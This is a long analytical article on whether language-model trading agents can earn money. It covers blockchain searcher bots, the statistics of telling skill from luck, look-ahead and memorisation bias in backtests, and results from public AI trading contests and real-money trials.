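Searching suits an AI agent in some ways. The blockchain's records are public, and anyone can submit a transaction. A language model is too slow to choose each trade, but it can write a program that chooses them. Wen and colleagues had AI agents write and repair searcher bots in advance, for less than $60 in model costs. Even the slowest of the bots they timed on Ethereum usually planned a trade in under 0.7 seconds, well within the 12 seconds between blocks.

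Wen and colleagues tested the bots by replaying past blocks from Ethereum and two other networks, and many of the simulated trades made a profit. But a replay has no live rivals who raise their bids, and the team assumed unlimited capital. In one strategy, 84 percent of the profitable cases earned less than 0.01 ether, about $24 at the May 2025 price. The cases that earned at least 10 ether needed an average of 4,259 ether in capital, or about $10 million.

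The results for smaller searchers on Ethereum are more encouraging. The searcher with the lowest volume in Wu and colleagues' sample traded $35.5 million in total and kept about $201,000, enough to cover yearly bills of $12,000 for more than 16 years. Searchers that specialised in less popular tokens typically made trades of under $5,000, so a $10,000 account could be enough for an agent, although it would need money on both exchanges. But Wu and colleagues selected the searchers with the most volume, so their sample leaves out everyone who tried and failed.

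Margins are also thin. The 19 searchers together kept about 3.7 basis points of the amount they traded, if they paid Binance's lowest fee of about 1.7 basis points, as Wu and colleagues assumed. The hypothetical agent, which pays a fee of 4 basis points, would keep less than half of that margin.

Sandwich attacks on Ethereum earn much less when more bots compete for them. The network occasionally discards a block that arrived too late, which reveals the private orders inside it. When those orders also reappeared in the public mempool, where many bots could see them, sandwichers paid 76 percent of their gross profit in fees and the median attack earned one cent. When only the discarded block had revealed the orders, sandwichers paid 11 percent and the median attack earned $37. This evidence covers only sandwiches, but an arbitrage trade that every bot can see should lose its profit in the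 same way.

On the secondary networks, searchers can't see pending orders, so their bots send speculative transactions that check for a price difference and trade if they find one. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) reports that such bots accounted for 51 percent of the computing capacity used on Base during the study period. According to *There Will Be Spam* (2026), the vast majority of these attempts earn nothing. If each attempt costs 2 cents and the winner gets $1, fifty equally fast bots reduce the expected profit to zero.

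Some bots are also faster than others. *When Priority Fails* (2025) found that failed transactions cluster at the very start of blocks on fast networks such as Arbitrum, which suggests that searchers there compete on speed rather than fees. The model in *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026) predicts that the minimum transaction fee directly determines whether speculative attempts are profitable, so a small change in a network's rules can end the business.

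Solana seems the most open to new bots, with 8,631 sandwich bots that kept an average of $40,000 each over three years. This average also leaves out the failures, because Heimbach and colleagues counted only bots that made at least 100 sandwiches and profited from at least 60 percent of them. About a quarter of the bots made more than 90 percent of the attacks. A new bot would also need a way to see other people's orders, and Solana's main public source for these closed in March 2024. The profits came directly from other traders, so they are weak evidence of what an agent could earn from arbitrage.

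A newcomer's best opportunity may be a new network or exchange that established searchers have not reached yet. Wen and colleagues call this early stage a "vacuum period" and argue that AI agents could adapt a bot to a new network quickly enough to exploit this period. Early entry seems to have paid off on the Tron blockchain, where the largest sandwich bot had no persistent rival for about six months and grossed three times as much as the next largest. But if $60 of model time is enough to enter a new market, rivals can enter for the same amount, and an agent would have to keep finding new markets to replace its income.

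## How to tell a trading agent's skill from luck and leaked information

Anyone can add up a searcher's revenue from public blockchain records. Most claims that language models can trade are based on weaker evidence, either a few weeks of trading or a backtest, which simulates how a strategy would have done on past prices. Either can show a large profit even when the agent has no skill.

### How long a record has to be

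Luck distorts a trader's average return less as the record gets longer, as it does a fund manager's. For a record of T years with a Sharpe ratio of S, the t-statistic of the average return above the risk-free rate is

t ≈ S × √T

Researchers usually call a result significant if its t-statistic is above 2, which a trader without skill reaches about 2 percent of the time. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, three times what Thorp's figures imply for the S&P 500, needs about four years to have an even chance of reaching 2, and about eight years to have an 80 percent chance. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, an even chance takes about 16 years.

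An agent's measured average return depends only on the account's value at the start and the end, so logging the balance every three minutes gives no better estimate of its true average return than logging it once a month.

The table shows the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio, 1/√T, and the Sharpe ratio to expect from the best of several unskilled traders.

| Length of record | Standard error | Best of 8 without skill | Best of 100 without skill |
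|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.8 |
| 3 months | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

For an account with a yearly standard deviation of 60 percent, which is plausible in crypto, a Sharpe ratio of 7.3 over two weeks means a gain of about 17 percent. The winner of a two-week contest among eight traders would gain roughly that much by luck alone. The table assumes that the traders' results are independent. If they all hold the same coins, the winner's lead will be smaller, but they will all look skilled in a rising market.

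Skilled traders are also rare, which makes a good record less convincing. Suppose ten of 1,000 traders have a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and the rest have no skill. That share of skilled traders is roughly in line with the Taiwanese day traders, of whom fewer than 1 percent were reliably profitable. After four years, about five of the skilled traders and about 23 of the others would have a t-statistic above 2, so more than four in five of the significant records would belong to traders who were lucky.

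### Models that remember the test period

A backtest can cover 20 years in an afternoon, but this doesn't solve the problem of short records for a language model, because its training data includes information about those years. This is one form of look-ahead bias, an error in which a historical test lets the trader use information that did not exist at the time of the decision.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model named the right direction 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. For periods after the model's training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was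 not significantly different from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.52 for 2022, and the small model Llama 3.2 3B scored close to zero.

It's less clear how much this memory helps a trading agent. When Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna recent prices and asked for a forecast, showing it the shares' real names did not improve its answers. But *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), which tested agents that trade around company earnings reports, found that none beat five simple controls except in runs with real names, where the model may have remembered the share. Memory probably matters more for some tasks than others, so a tester can't assume it is harmless.

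Hiding names and dates reduces the problem of leaked information, but Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, a review of 18 studies, that the remaining details may still identify the period. They add that a model's failure to recall something when asked doesn't prove that the information is absent from the model.

Another remedy is to test only on dates after the model's training data ends. StockBench (2025), a benchmark in which models trade shares using prices, company accounts and news, does this with a main test that runs from March to June 2025. This keeps the model from relying on memory but excludes most of the sample. Over four months, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1.7.

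Comparing results before and after the model's training cutoff doesn't reliably separate skill from leaked information either. Wang cites *Profit Mirage* (2025), which reports that agents' backtested returns vanish after the period the model knows about. The model's memory of that period could explain the earlier returns, but Xu and colleagues point out that market conditions also differ between the two periods.

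### News, shares and dates that reveal the future

A backtest can also leak information when it matches news to prices. American stock exchanges close at 16:00 New York time, and companies often announce results shortly afterwards. If the test matches them only by date, a headline from 16:05 is paired with that day's 16:00 price. The simulated agent then buys at 16:00 because of news that came out five minutes later, and gains from the whole price jump that follows.

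Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and bets against the share after a miss or a cut. On news from 2026, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when headlines were matched to prices by date. It lost 6.7 when Wang released each headline at its true time and traded at the next opening price. The difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close, on which the rule earned 103.0 basis points per trade with date matching and lost 8.3 with true times.

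Two of Wang's language-model agents saw the evening's headlines before they came out, but their returns did not improve because their orders still filled at the next morning's price, which already reflected the news. Results are least reliable when a test makes both mistakes, showing the news early and letting the agent trade at the old price.

To look for such leaks, Wang replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then checks that what the agent saw up to that day stays exactly the same. Wang tested this method by planting leaks. In the 2026 tests, checking three fixed days missed every one-day leak because the agents made decisions only every fifth day. Checking the days when they made decisions caught all 48 planted leaks.

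Choosing the test shares with hindsight can inflate results even if every headline has the right timestamp. Wang's own benchmark uses 56 of the largest American companies in 2026, which nobody could have known in January 2020. An equal investment in each returned 40.1 percent in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 17.2 percent. An agent that picked from this list at random and stayed fully invested would on average have beaten the fund by about 23 percentage points.

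Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* that published tests often use a handful of famous winners such as Tesla and Amazon, which can make an agent look more skilled than it is. Leaving out companies that went bankrupt or left the exchange has a similar effect, known as survivorship bias.

Another leak can occur during validation, when developers tune an agent on some days and check it on others. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026) describes tests in which agents ranked futures contracts by their return over the next 20 days. For two neighbouring trading days, those 20-day periods share 19 days. If a developer trains the agent on Monday and checks it on Tuesday, the training data already includes most of the period used to calculate Tuesday's return.

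When validation days were chosen at random, the rank correlation on those days was more than 0.2 higher than on a private test in 26 of 28 runs. When the validation split followed date order, the median score over 115 runs was 0.009 below the private test. An error of 0.2 is very large in this field. Wang found a statistically significant rank correlation of only 0.021 between GPT-5.6 Luna's reading of headlines and the next day's returns.

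### Costs and the best of many tries

Trading on GPT-5.6 Luna's reading of headlines would have meant replacing 82 percent of the top-ranked shares every day. Wang calculates that a trading cost of 2.7 basis points each way would have erased the gain, and the hypothetical agent with $10,000 pays more than that, at 5.5 basis points.

Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system in which several language models play the roles in a trading firm. The reproduction traded five stocks over one year, and its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them. The standard error of a one-year Sharpe ratio is about 1, so neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

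The number of attempts matters as much as the result. Suppose a developer tests 12 versions of an agent, combining four prompts with three memory settings. Even if none of them has any skill, the best of 12 independent versions would be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 1.6 over one year. If the developer runs each version five times and publishes the best of the 60 runs, the figure can rise to 2.3. Xu and colleagues found that FinMem, a well-known trading agent, took its risk setting from the version that earned the most during the test itself.

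One simple correction is to divide the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tries. The t-statistic then has to reach about 2.8 for the best of eight tries and 3.5 for the best of a hundred. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would need about 8 years to reach the first threshold and about 12 to reach the second.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, a more careful version, tests whether the winner did better than the best of all the trials would be expected to do by luck alone. It also allows for returns with unusually large swings. The calculation requires the number of independent trials, which is hard to know because agents given ten similar prompts will often make the same trades. Xu and colleagues found no such correction in any of the studies they reviewed.

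Even a comparison between two prompts can mislead a developer who relies on a single study. In a pilot with three models, Wang added four risk rules to the prompt, such as holding at least 30 percent in cash in uncertain markets. Returns rose by 7.3 percentage points on average, and the rules helped in eight of nine comparisons. In a second study with GPT-5.6 Luna alone, returns fell by 7.5 percentage points with the same rules. Neither change was statistically significant.

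### Six models in three markets

Wang's study centers on a benchmark, rta-bench-1, designed to separate skill from these other sources of return. It covers a rising market from January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta completed a total of 91 runs.

Each run started with $100,000 in simulated money. After every fifth market close, the agent received prices, technical indicators, its current holdings and up to three recent headlines per share. It could hold up to ten of the 56 shares but could not borrow or bet on prices falling. Orders filled at the next opening price, with costs of at least 5 basis points.

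In 43 named runs, the agent saw the companies' real names and the real dates. In 48 blind runs, it saw codes such as S01 instead of names, numbered days instead of dates, and price series that all started at 100. The table shows the average total return of the blind runs, in percent.

| | 2026 rally | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 | −3.7 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 | −8.4 | +13.7 |
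| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | −5.3 | +16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 | +0.4 | +25.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | +10.6 |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |

All six models beat the index fund in 2022, when they kept more than half of their money in cash. Holding that much cash reduces losses in a falling market, so the result doesn't show that they were skilled at avoiding losses. They also timed the 2020 crash badly. On average they had 69 percent of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14 percent at its lowest point, and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

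To separate skill from exposure, Wang regressed each run's daily returns on four factors: the market, small companies, growth companies, and shares that had recently risen. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 2022 run shows why the market factor alone isn't enough. Its beta was 0.55, so the market's 18.6 percent fall should have cost it about 10 percent, yet it gained 0.4 percent. With all four factors included, its alpha (the return they don't explain) was −0.5 percent a year, so that difference wasn't evidence of skill. The agents had mostly leaned away from growth companies, whose shares fell much further than the rest of the market that year.

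None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. The average was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1. In the median run, exposure to the four factors accounted for 78 percent of the return.

Luck made a large difference between runs. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, which assigned the codes in blind runs, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. GPT-5.6 Luna traded 2026 twice with the same seed, on slightly different versions of the software, and returned 1.5 percent and then 16.1 percent. Someone who saw only the second run would think the agent had beaten the index with little market exposure.

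A tester can also score each of an agent's decisions. Wang compared each of the agents' 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a random share from the same sector on the same day. Without skill, a run should rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the agents ranked at the 54th. Seven runs were in the top 5 percent and six in the bottom 5 percent, so the agents showed no clear tendency towards good decisions. The shares they sold beat the index by 0.32 percent over the next five days.

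Reading the news didn't help the agents either. All five models that traded regularly preferred shares with good headlines, but the headline score had almost no relation to the following week's return. When Wang removed the headlines for two models, their returns changed by −0.3 points on average, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7. Giving each share another company's headlines also made no significant difference. The intervals are wide enough to include a small benefit, though. An extra 3 percent a year on $10,000 is $300, which would matter to an agent with low expenses.

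The lack of a significant alpha in any one run is only weak evidence against skill, because the standard error was about 7.2 percent a year. A run would have needed an alpha of around 14 percent to be statistically significant. An agent as good as the top one in forty fund managers, with a true alpha of 2.5 percent, would need about 33 years of such results to reach significance. The average across all runs is more informative, and it nearly rules out a positive alpha for the group as a whole, though one of the six models could still have a small one.

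This single-author preprint tested small and mid-size models without research tools or long-term memory, and it ran each Claude model with only one seed. The models made decisions weekly, so they couldn't exploit an advantage that lasts minutes or hours. They traded only shares of very large American companies, while Lopez-Lira and Tang found that price drift after news was strongest in small ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a larger model that researches neglected companies would perform.

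### Longer histories and other markets

Li and colleagues built the FINSABER testing framework to see whether published agents still did well over longer periods and across more stocks. FinMem reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for its agent trading Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023. When Li and colleagues ran the agent on the same stock and dates, they got 0.93 with the model GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with the larger GPT-4o.

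They then tested FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, on up to two decades of data, including companies that had since left the stock market. On randomly chosen shares, buying and holding earned 6.7 percent a year with an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32. FinAgent earned 4.5 percent with a ratio of 0.09, and FinMem lost 0.1 percent a year. On shares that had recently risen, FinAgent earned more than buying and holding, 14.0 percent against 9.9, but its average Sharpe ratio was still lower. The agents were too cautious in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones.

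The models' training data probably covered most of those years, which should have helped them if it had any effect. This makes their poor results more convincing than good ones would have been. But both agents are older designs, so FINSABER is better evidence about the claims made for those agents than about what a current model could do.

*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes KTD-Fin, a benchmark that uses the 300 companies in a major Chinese share index and hides their identities to four degrees. The agents see only prices and figures calculated from them, so a model that mentions a company's brand or industry in its reasoning must be drawing on its training. The test charges 5 basis points for a purchase and 15 for a sale. According to Wang, most of what language-model agents earned in the test came from exposure to the market and to investment styles, so the same pattern appears outside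 the United States.

Most of the favourable results come from studies with weaker controls. In Xu and colleagues' review, none of the 18 studies gave full details of when information became available, what the model might remember, how the shares were chosen, trading costs, and how many versions were tried. Eight of the ten studies with real market prices and clear dates had no continuous test of at least a year. The reviewers picked the studies by judgment rather than at random, and they assessed what each paper reported without rerunning the agents. Readers can't tell whether a poorly reported result is true or false.

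### JPMorgan's winning agents

In July 2026, researchers at JPMorgan announced a more favourable result. NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan Builds AI Agents That Beat 60/40 Model in Backtests* reports that they built eight agents on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agent judged whether growth and inflation were rising or falling, then moved money between shares and bonds. Over two decades of past data, the best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than a standard portfolio of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds, and its returns varied less.

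PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) says that all eight agents beat the standard portfolio, but doesn't mention that the comparison was adjusted for risk. An agent can have a higher Sharpe ratio than the portfolio and still earn less money, which matters if it has to cover its own expenses.

Inc. Russia reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 for the best agent and 0.61 for the standard portfolio over twenty years, which is a respectable sample. Whether the gap of 0.34 is larger than luck would produce depends on how closely the two portfolios moved together. Because this agent was the best of eight, the gap needs a t-statistic of 2.8. It would be about 3.4 if the correlation between the two portfolios' returns were 0.9, but only about 1.5 if the correlation were 0.5. All eight agents beat the standard portfolio, which adds some support,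 though less than eight independent successes would, because the agents used similar models on the same history.

A more serious concern is that the models may have remembered the test period. They had almost certainly read about the financial crisis of 2008 and the crash of 2020, and a few such events can decide the result of a 20-year test. An agent that avoided one fall of about an eighth and otherwise matched the standard portfolio would return roughly 0.7 percentage points a year more over that period. Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, reports that the researchers could not rule out that the agents had "essentially cheated". The researchers also warned against accepting "in-sample" answers, meaning results on data the model has already learned from.

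Wang's finding that memory did not improve forecasts is only partly reassuring, because a model can recall that shares crashed in 2008 much more easily than it can recall how one company's shares moved over 20 days in 2022.

The agents' lower risk may also come from holding more bonds, which requires no forecasting. The largest fall was 19.8 percent for the best agent and 37 percent for the standard portfolio, but a standard portfolio with more bonds would also have fallen less. A fairer test would compare the agent with a fixed portfolio that has the same average share of bonds, after trading costs for both.

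Even if the whole gain were real, an extra 0.7 percent a year would earn a self-funding agent only $70 on $10,000. The agent would need about $1.7 million to pay a $12,000 bill from one year's extra return.

### Judging a claimed record

These steps put the quickest checks first, so that a weak claim fails early:

1. Ask for the account's daily value, every trade, and the results of all the versions and runs the developer tried. A return figure alone can't be checked.
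2. Subtract fees, spread, price impact, financing and the model's bill, using the amount of money the agent will really have.
3. Multiply the yearly Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years. Look for at least 2 from a single attempt, 2.8 from the best of eight and 3.5 from the best of a hundred.
4. Calculate alpha against the market and common styles, and apply the same thresholds to its t-statistic. A quick alternative is to compare the agent with a mix of index fund and cash that has the same average exposure.
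5. If the record is a backtest, compare its dates with the end of the model's training data. Run the test again with names and dates hidden, and give little weight to a profit that disappears.
6. Check that news carries the time it came out, that orders fill at a later price, that the list of shares predates the test, and that validation days come after training days.
7. Compare each trade with random choices from the same sector on the same day. This gives hundreds of observations where the yearly return gives one.
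8. If the record passes, stop changing the agent and let it trade a small sum on new days. A few weeks will reveal faulty orders and unexpected costs, but it takes years to confirm an edge of ordinary size.

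## What happened when language models traded stocks, currencies and crypto

Live trials avoid the worst problem with backtests, which is that a model's training data may include the prices it is tested on. Start-ups and university researchers have run public trials since October 2025. Some used real money, and others simulated trades at live market prices (paper trading). The best-known trial is Alpha Arena, the Nof1 contest in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its $1,840 on bitcoin.

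### Six models trading crypto

Alpha Arena's first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025 on Hyperliquid, an exchange for perpetual futures. Six models each traded $10,000 of real money without human intervention, using the same prompt and the same kind of price data. Two made a profit and four lost at least 30 percent.

Early leads did not last. Claude's account had reached $12,296 by 20 October, just before its bitcoin trade closed, but it ended the season below $7,000. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that DeepSeek v3.1 was at one point more than $13,000 in profit. It finished with a gain of $489.

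Reports differ on how much money the losing models had left. ForkLog gives balances that it attributes to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives percentages, which the table converts to dollars.

| Model | Balance in ForkLog | Balance from Sina's percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
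| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,470 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,734 |
| All six | $42,298 | $43,173 |

Gemini's balance on each list is close to Grok's on the other, so one list may have their names swapped. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also reports a 63 percent loss for GPT-5, which supports Sina's figure, and ForkLog reports that the contest's own website showed worse results than Azhang's list. The disagreement hardly matters for judging the contest, since the six models together lost between 28 and 30 percent on either list.

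The luckiest of six unskilled traders could easily make 22 percent in 17 days with leverage, so Qwen's gain does not prove skill. The losses are also weak evidence of how well a model could trade, because Nof1 deliberately made the test hard. The models received only numbers, which Azhang says they handle badly, and had no record of their earlier decisions. They could close a position but could not make it larger or smaller.

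The models had clearly different trading habits in the contest. Qwen made 43 trades over the season and Gemini made 238. Claude rarely bet on a falling price, while GPT-5, Grok and Gemini often did. In Nof1's runs, Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence in its trades and GPT-5 the lowest, but these scores seemed unrelated to how well the models traded. Nof1's prompt nevertheless tied the size of each position to the model's confidence. This is a poor way to size positions, since the Kelly rule for bet sizing needs an estimate of the real edge.

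### Eight models trading technology shares

Nof1 ran its next contest, Season 1.5, from 20 November 2025 to early December. Eight models traded tokens that track the Nasdaq-100 index and several technology shares, including Tesla, Nvidia and Microsoft. Each model competed in four versions of the contest, with a separate $10,000 in each. One version had no extra rules, another required strict stop-losses, a third showed each model its rivals' balances and ranks, and the last lifted the limits on leverage.

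Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and together they lost about a third of their $320,000. In May 2026, Bloomberg described a contest without naming its season, but the results were the same, so both reports evidently cover Season 1.5.

The best model, Grok 4.20, gained 34.6 percent in the version where it could see its rivals' results, and 12.1 percent across all four versions. Its accounts in the other three versions therefore gained less than 5 percent on average, while the other seven models lost about 40 percent.

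Grok made 158 trades in its best contest, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. If each trade cost 5.5 basis points, as for the hypothetical agent with $10,000, Qwen's trades would have cost 78 percent of its average position and Grok's 9 percent. But Qwen had won Season 1 with only 43 trades, so how often a model trades seems to depend at least as much on the market and the harness as on the model.

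Jim Moran of the Flat Circle blog tracked 11 public arenas in which AI models compete in financial markets. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. If the median model were equally likely to gain or lose in each arena, it would make money in two or fewer about 3 percent of the time. The true probability is higher, because arenas that test similar models in the same months tend to give similar results. Moran considers most of the arenas too short and noisy for firm conclusions.

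Many organisers set up their arenas to promote other products, so they would probably have preferred better results. University researchers reached a similar conclusion using simulated money. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), agents started with $10,000 each in November 2025 and traded American shares every hour. Models that were good at finding information and explaining financial concepts often failed to notice important events or to reason carefully about them while trading.

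### Real money in 3,505 vaults

The arenas had at most a few dozen accounts each, while Barton and colleagues had records from thousands. Their laboratory, DXRG, ran DX Terminal Pro, the contest in which nearly half the agents bought the same token within an hour. Users put real ether into 3,505 vaults, and a Qwen model traded each vault for its owner. For 21 days from 26 February 2026, the agents could trade 12 memecoins, tokens that are usually named after a joke and have no business behind them. Each agent could buy, sell or wait about every five minutes.

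16.2 percent of the vaults ended in profit, and the median vault ended with 49.2 percent of its stake. Owners as a group did much better, withdrawing 92 percent of the ether they had deposited. Perhaps larger vaults lost less, or some owners withdrew their money before the agent had traded much of it.

High fees could explain much of the median loss. The contest charged 2.3 percent per swap, so a token had to rise by 4.8 percent for an agent to buy and sell it without losing money. Swapping the whole balance about 30 times would halve an account through fees alone. The average vault made about 86 blockchain transactions, though many of those may have used only part of the balance. The contest also eliminated the weakest token at intervals. DX Terminal Pro is therefore poor evidence of whether the model could pick good tokens.

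The agents also grew more alike. For any two vaults, the tokens held by both made up 30 percent of the tokens held by either at the start and 47 percent at the end. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten vaults sold within ten minutes of each other. Each sale lowers the pool's price, so an agent that decides to sell a minute after the others gets less money.

The 87 owners who controlled their agents only with sliders, and never by chat, had the best results, with 41 percent making a profit. But the group was small and its members had chosen this method themselves, so the sliders may not have been the cause.

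### A second fleet, mostly on paper

DXRG's next platform, DXAP, started in June 2026. Its users created between 500 and 599 agents, which traded perpetual futures at Hyperliquid's live prices. Most of the active agents ran on qwen3.7-plus and had $10,000 of simulated money. A few users traded real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000.

Between 8 June and 26 July, the fleet lost $148,000 before fees, and $217,000 with a fee of 5.5 basis points on every order. The $69,000 in fees means the agents traded about $125 million in total. They would probably have lost more with real money, because the simulation filled orders at the current price without price impact, left out funding payments, and let losing positions run about twice as far as Hyperliquid would before liquidating them.

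Barton and colleagues also compared the agents with human traders on Hyperliquid over a few days in August.

| | DXAP agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips that made money, over 4 days | 41% of 353 | 50% of 16,009 |
| Median return per round trip | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Median time a position stayed open | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| New positions that bet on a rise | about 78% | about 60% |
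| Accounts in profit over the week | 15% | 53% |

The human traders came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful people, so the agents probably trailed ordinary traders by less than the table shows. Four days is also a very short period. Barton and colleagues warn that error estimates based on individual positions are about 2.5 times too small, because positions opened on the same day depend on the same market. With that correction, the agents' win rate has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the 9-point gap could be due to chance.

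The dollar losses are more convincing because they cover seven weeks. DXRG also had a commercial reason to report good results from its own platform, which makes the poor results easier to believe. It has retracted three earlier findings, including two claims that a particular group of agents was profitable.

### Why the second fleet lost money

The most damaging fault was in the size of the bets. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile the price had been over the previous 24 hours. Hourly returns had a standard deviation of 0.31 percent in the calmest group and 1.75 percent in the most volatile, but the median leverage was 5 times in every group.

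A typical swing over a day is about √24, or 4.9, times a typical swing over an hour. With leverage of 5, a typical daily swing therefore equals 8 percent of the money behind a position in the calmest group and 43 percent in the wildest. The Kelly rule sizes bets with the same expected excess return in inverse proportion to their variance, so a position in the wildest group should have been about 3 percent as large as one in the calmest. The agents' positions there were larger. The median return fell from −0.11 percent in the calmest group to −0.98 percent in the wildest, and the share of positions that ended in liquidation rose from 0.7 to 4.3 percent.

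The agents' leverage depended mainly on a risk slider that the owner had set, and almost not at all on the market. Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but these accounted for 74 percent of gross losses. Agents that followed momentum and had the highest setting for trading frequency held about 11 percent of the positions but had more than 60 percent of the liquidations.

DXRG tried requiring agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation, but this didn't help. Agents that stated this distance chose the same position sizes as those that didn't, and 5.8 percent of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.2 percent for the others. Barton and colleagues think the agents stated the distance mostly when they were about to make an aggressive bet.

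A direct limit seems to work better. In Wang's backtests, adding one rule about cash to the prompt reduced the share of an agent's money in stocks by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and the share fell in all six comparisons. A developer could also have the harness, rather than the model, calculate the position size from recent volatility, as DXRG now plans to do.

The agents' choice of what to trade depended heavily on which contracts they were shown. DXAP showed each agent the three contracts that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three with the most trading. Agents opened 46.5 percent of their new positions in these contracts, compared with the 8.9 percent expected from random choice. They opened about 1.75 times as many positions in the third-largest riser as in the fourth, which the list left out. The two were otherwise much alike, so the display must have caused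 most of the difference.

This steering cost the fleet little, between nothing and $17,000 by DXRG's estimate. It matters more as a sign that the models did not search carefully among the hundred or so contracts available. They also tended to chase prices. When agents joined a fast move, the price had already moved 1.4 percent in their direction over the previous four hours, and it barely changed on average over the next four.

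### Whether the agents let profits slip away

Barton and colleagues also fault the agents for failing to keep their gains. At some point in the first 24 hours after entry, 43.2 percent of positions were up at least 3 percent, but nearly half of these closed at a loss. Random price movements would produce a similar pattern, so the result may not reflect a weakness in the agents.

If a price moves at random with a daily standard deviation of σ, the probability that it is up by at least a at some point during the day is

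2 × (1 − Φ(a/σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable falls below z standard deviations above its average. With a at 3 percent and the volatility of each of DXRG's six groups, the average probability is 42 percent, almost exactly the share that Barton and colleagues found. The agents' positions seem to have reached a profit about as often as positions chosen at random would have.

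Many of the agents could not have taken those profits either. Most positions in the August comparison closed within about two hours, so a 24-hour window would include many gains that came after the agent had sold. Closing a position before it recovers is a mistake only if the agent could have predicted the recovery, and DXRG found that the information available before a trade barely predicted how much of a gain the agent would keep.

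Fixed exit rules would still have helped, but none of the 16 that DXRG tested would have made the fleet profitable. A stop-loss 2 percent from the entry price and a profit target 4 percent away would have improved the average result by 0.39 percent per position. About 60 percent of this improvement would have come from avoiding liquidations.

DXRG concludes that developers should improve the harness before looking for a better model. DXRG is a laboratory that builds such software, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its data support the claim that a better harness reduces losses, but there is much less evidence that one would create a profit. DXRG compared agents by trading style, prompt and starting date, and found no group with a statistically reliable gain. Giving the model 770,000 tokens of extra background made no significant difference to its choices.

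### From paper profits to real money

*Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed the same trading methods from a backtest to paper trading and then to real money. The study started with 32 methods, some based on language models and others on older kinds of machine learning, and tested them on ten large cryptocurrencies. Each method's settings stayed fixed after the backtest.

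The backtest predicted the paper-trading results poorly. On data from 2025, 23 of 24 conventional machine-learning methods made money and none of the language-model methods did. In paper trading from 4 June to 21 September 2026, two of the eight conventional methods still in the test made money, while all five remaining language-model methods did.

Bitcoin rose by 30.4 percent over the same period, and only one of the five did better, with a gain of 37.8 percent. That one took its trades and their sizes directly from a Qwen model.

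Bitcoin's rise also makes it harder to blame the market for the losses of DXRG's second fleet, which bet mostly on rising prices. Bitcoin gained about 17 percent between 4 June and 24 August, judging by Yu and colleagues' figures. But DXRG's agents traded about a hundred contracts, and some of those may have fallen while bitcoin rose.

On 24 August, Yu and colleagues began trading real money with four of the methods that had done best on paper after adjusting for market exposure. The table shows their total returns over the next four weeks, in percent.

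| Method | Backtest on these dates | Paper trading | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6.18 | 10.10 | 3.72 |
| LSTM | −2.25 | −0.48 | −0.33 |
| XGBoost | −3.60 | 0.34 | −0.79 |
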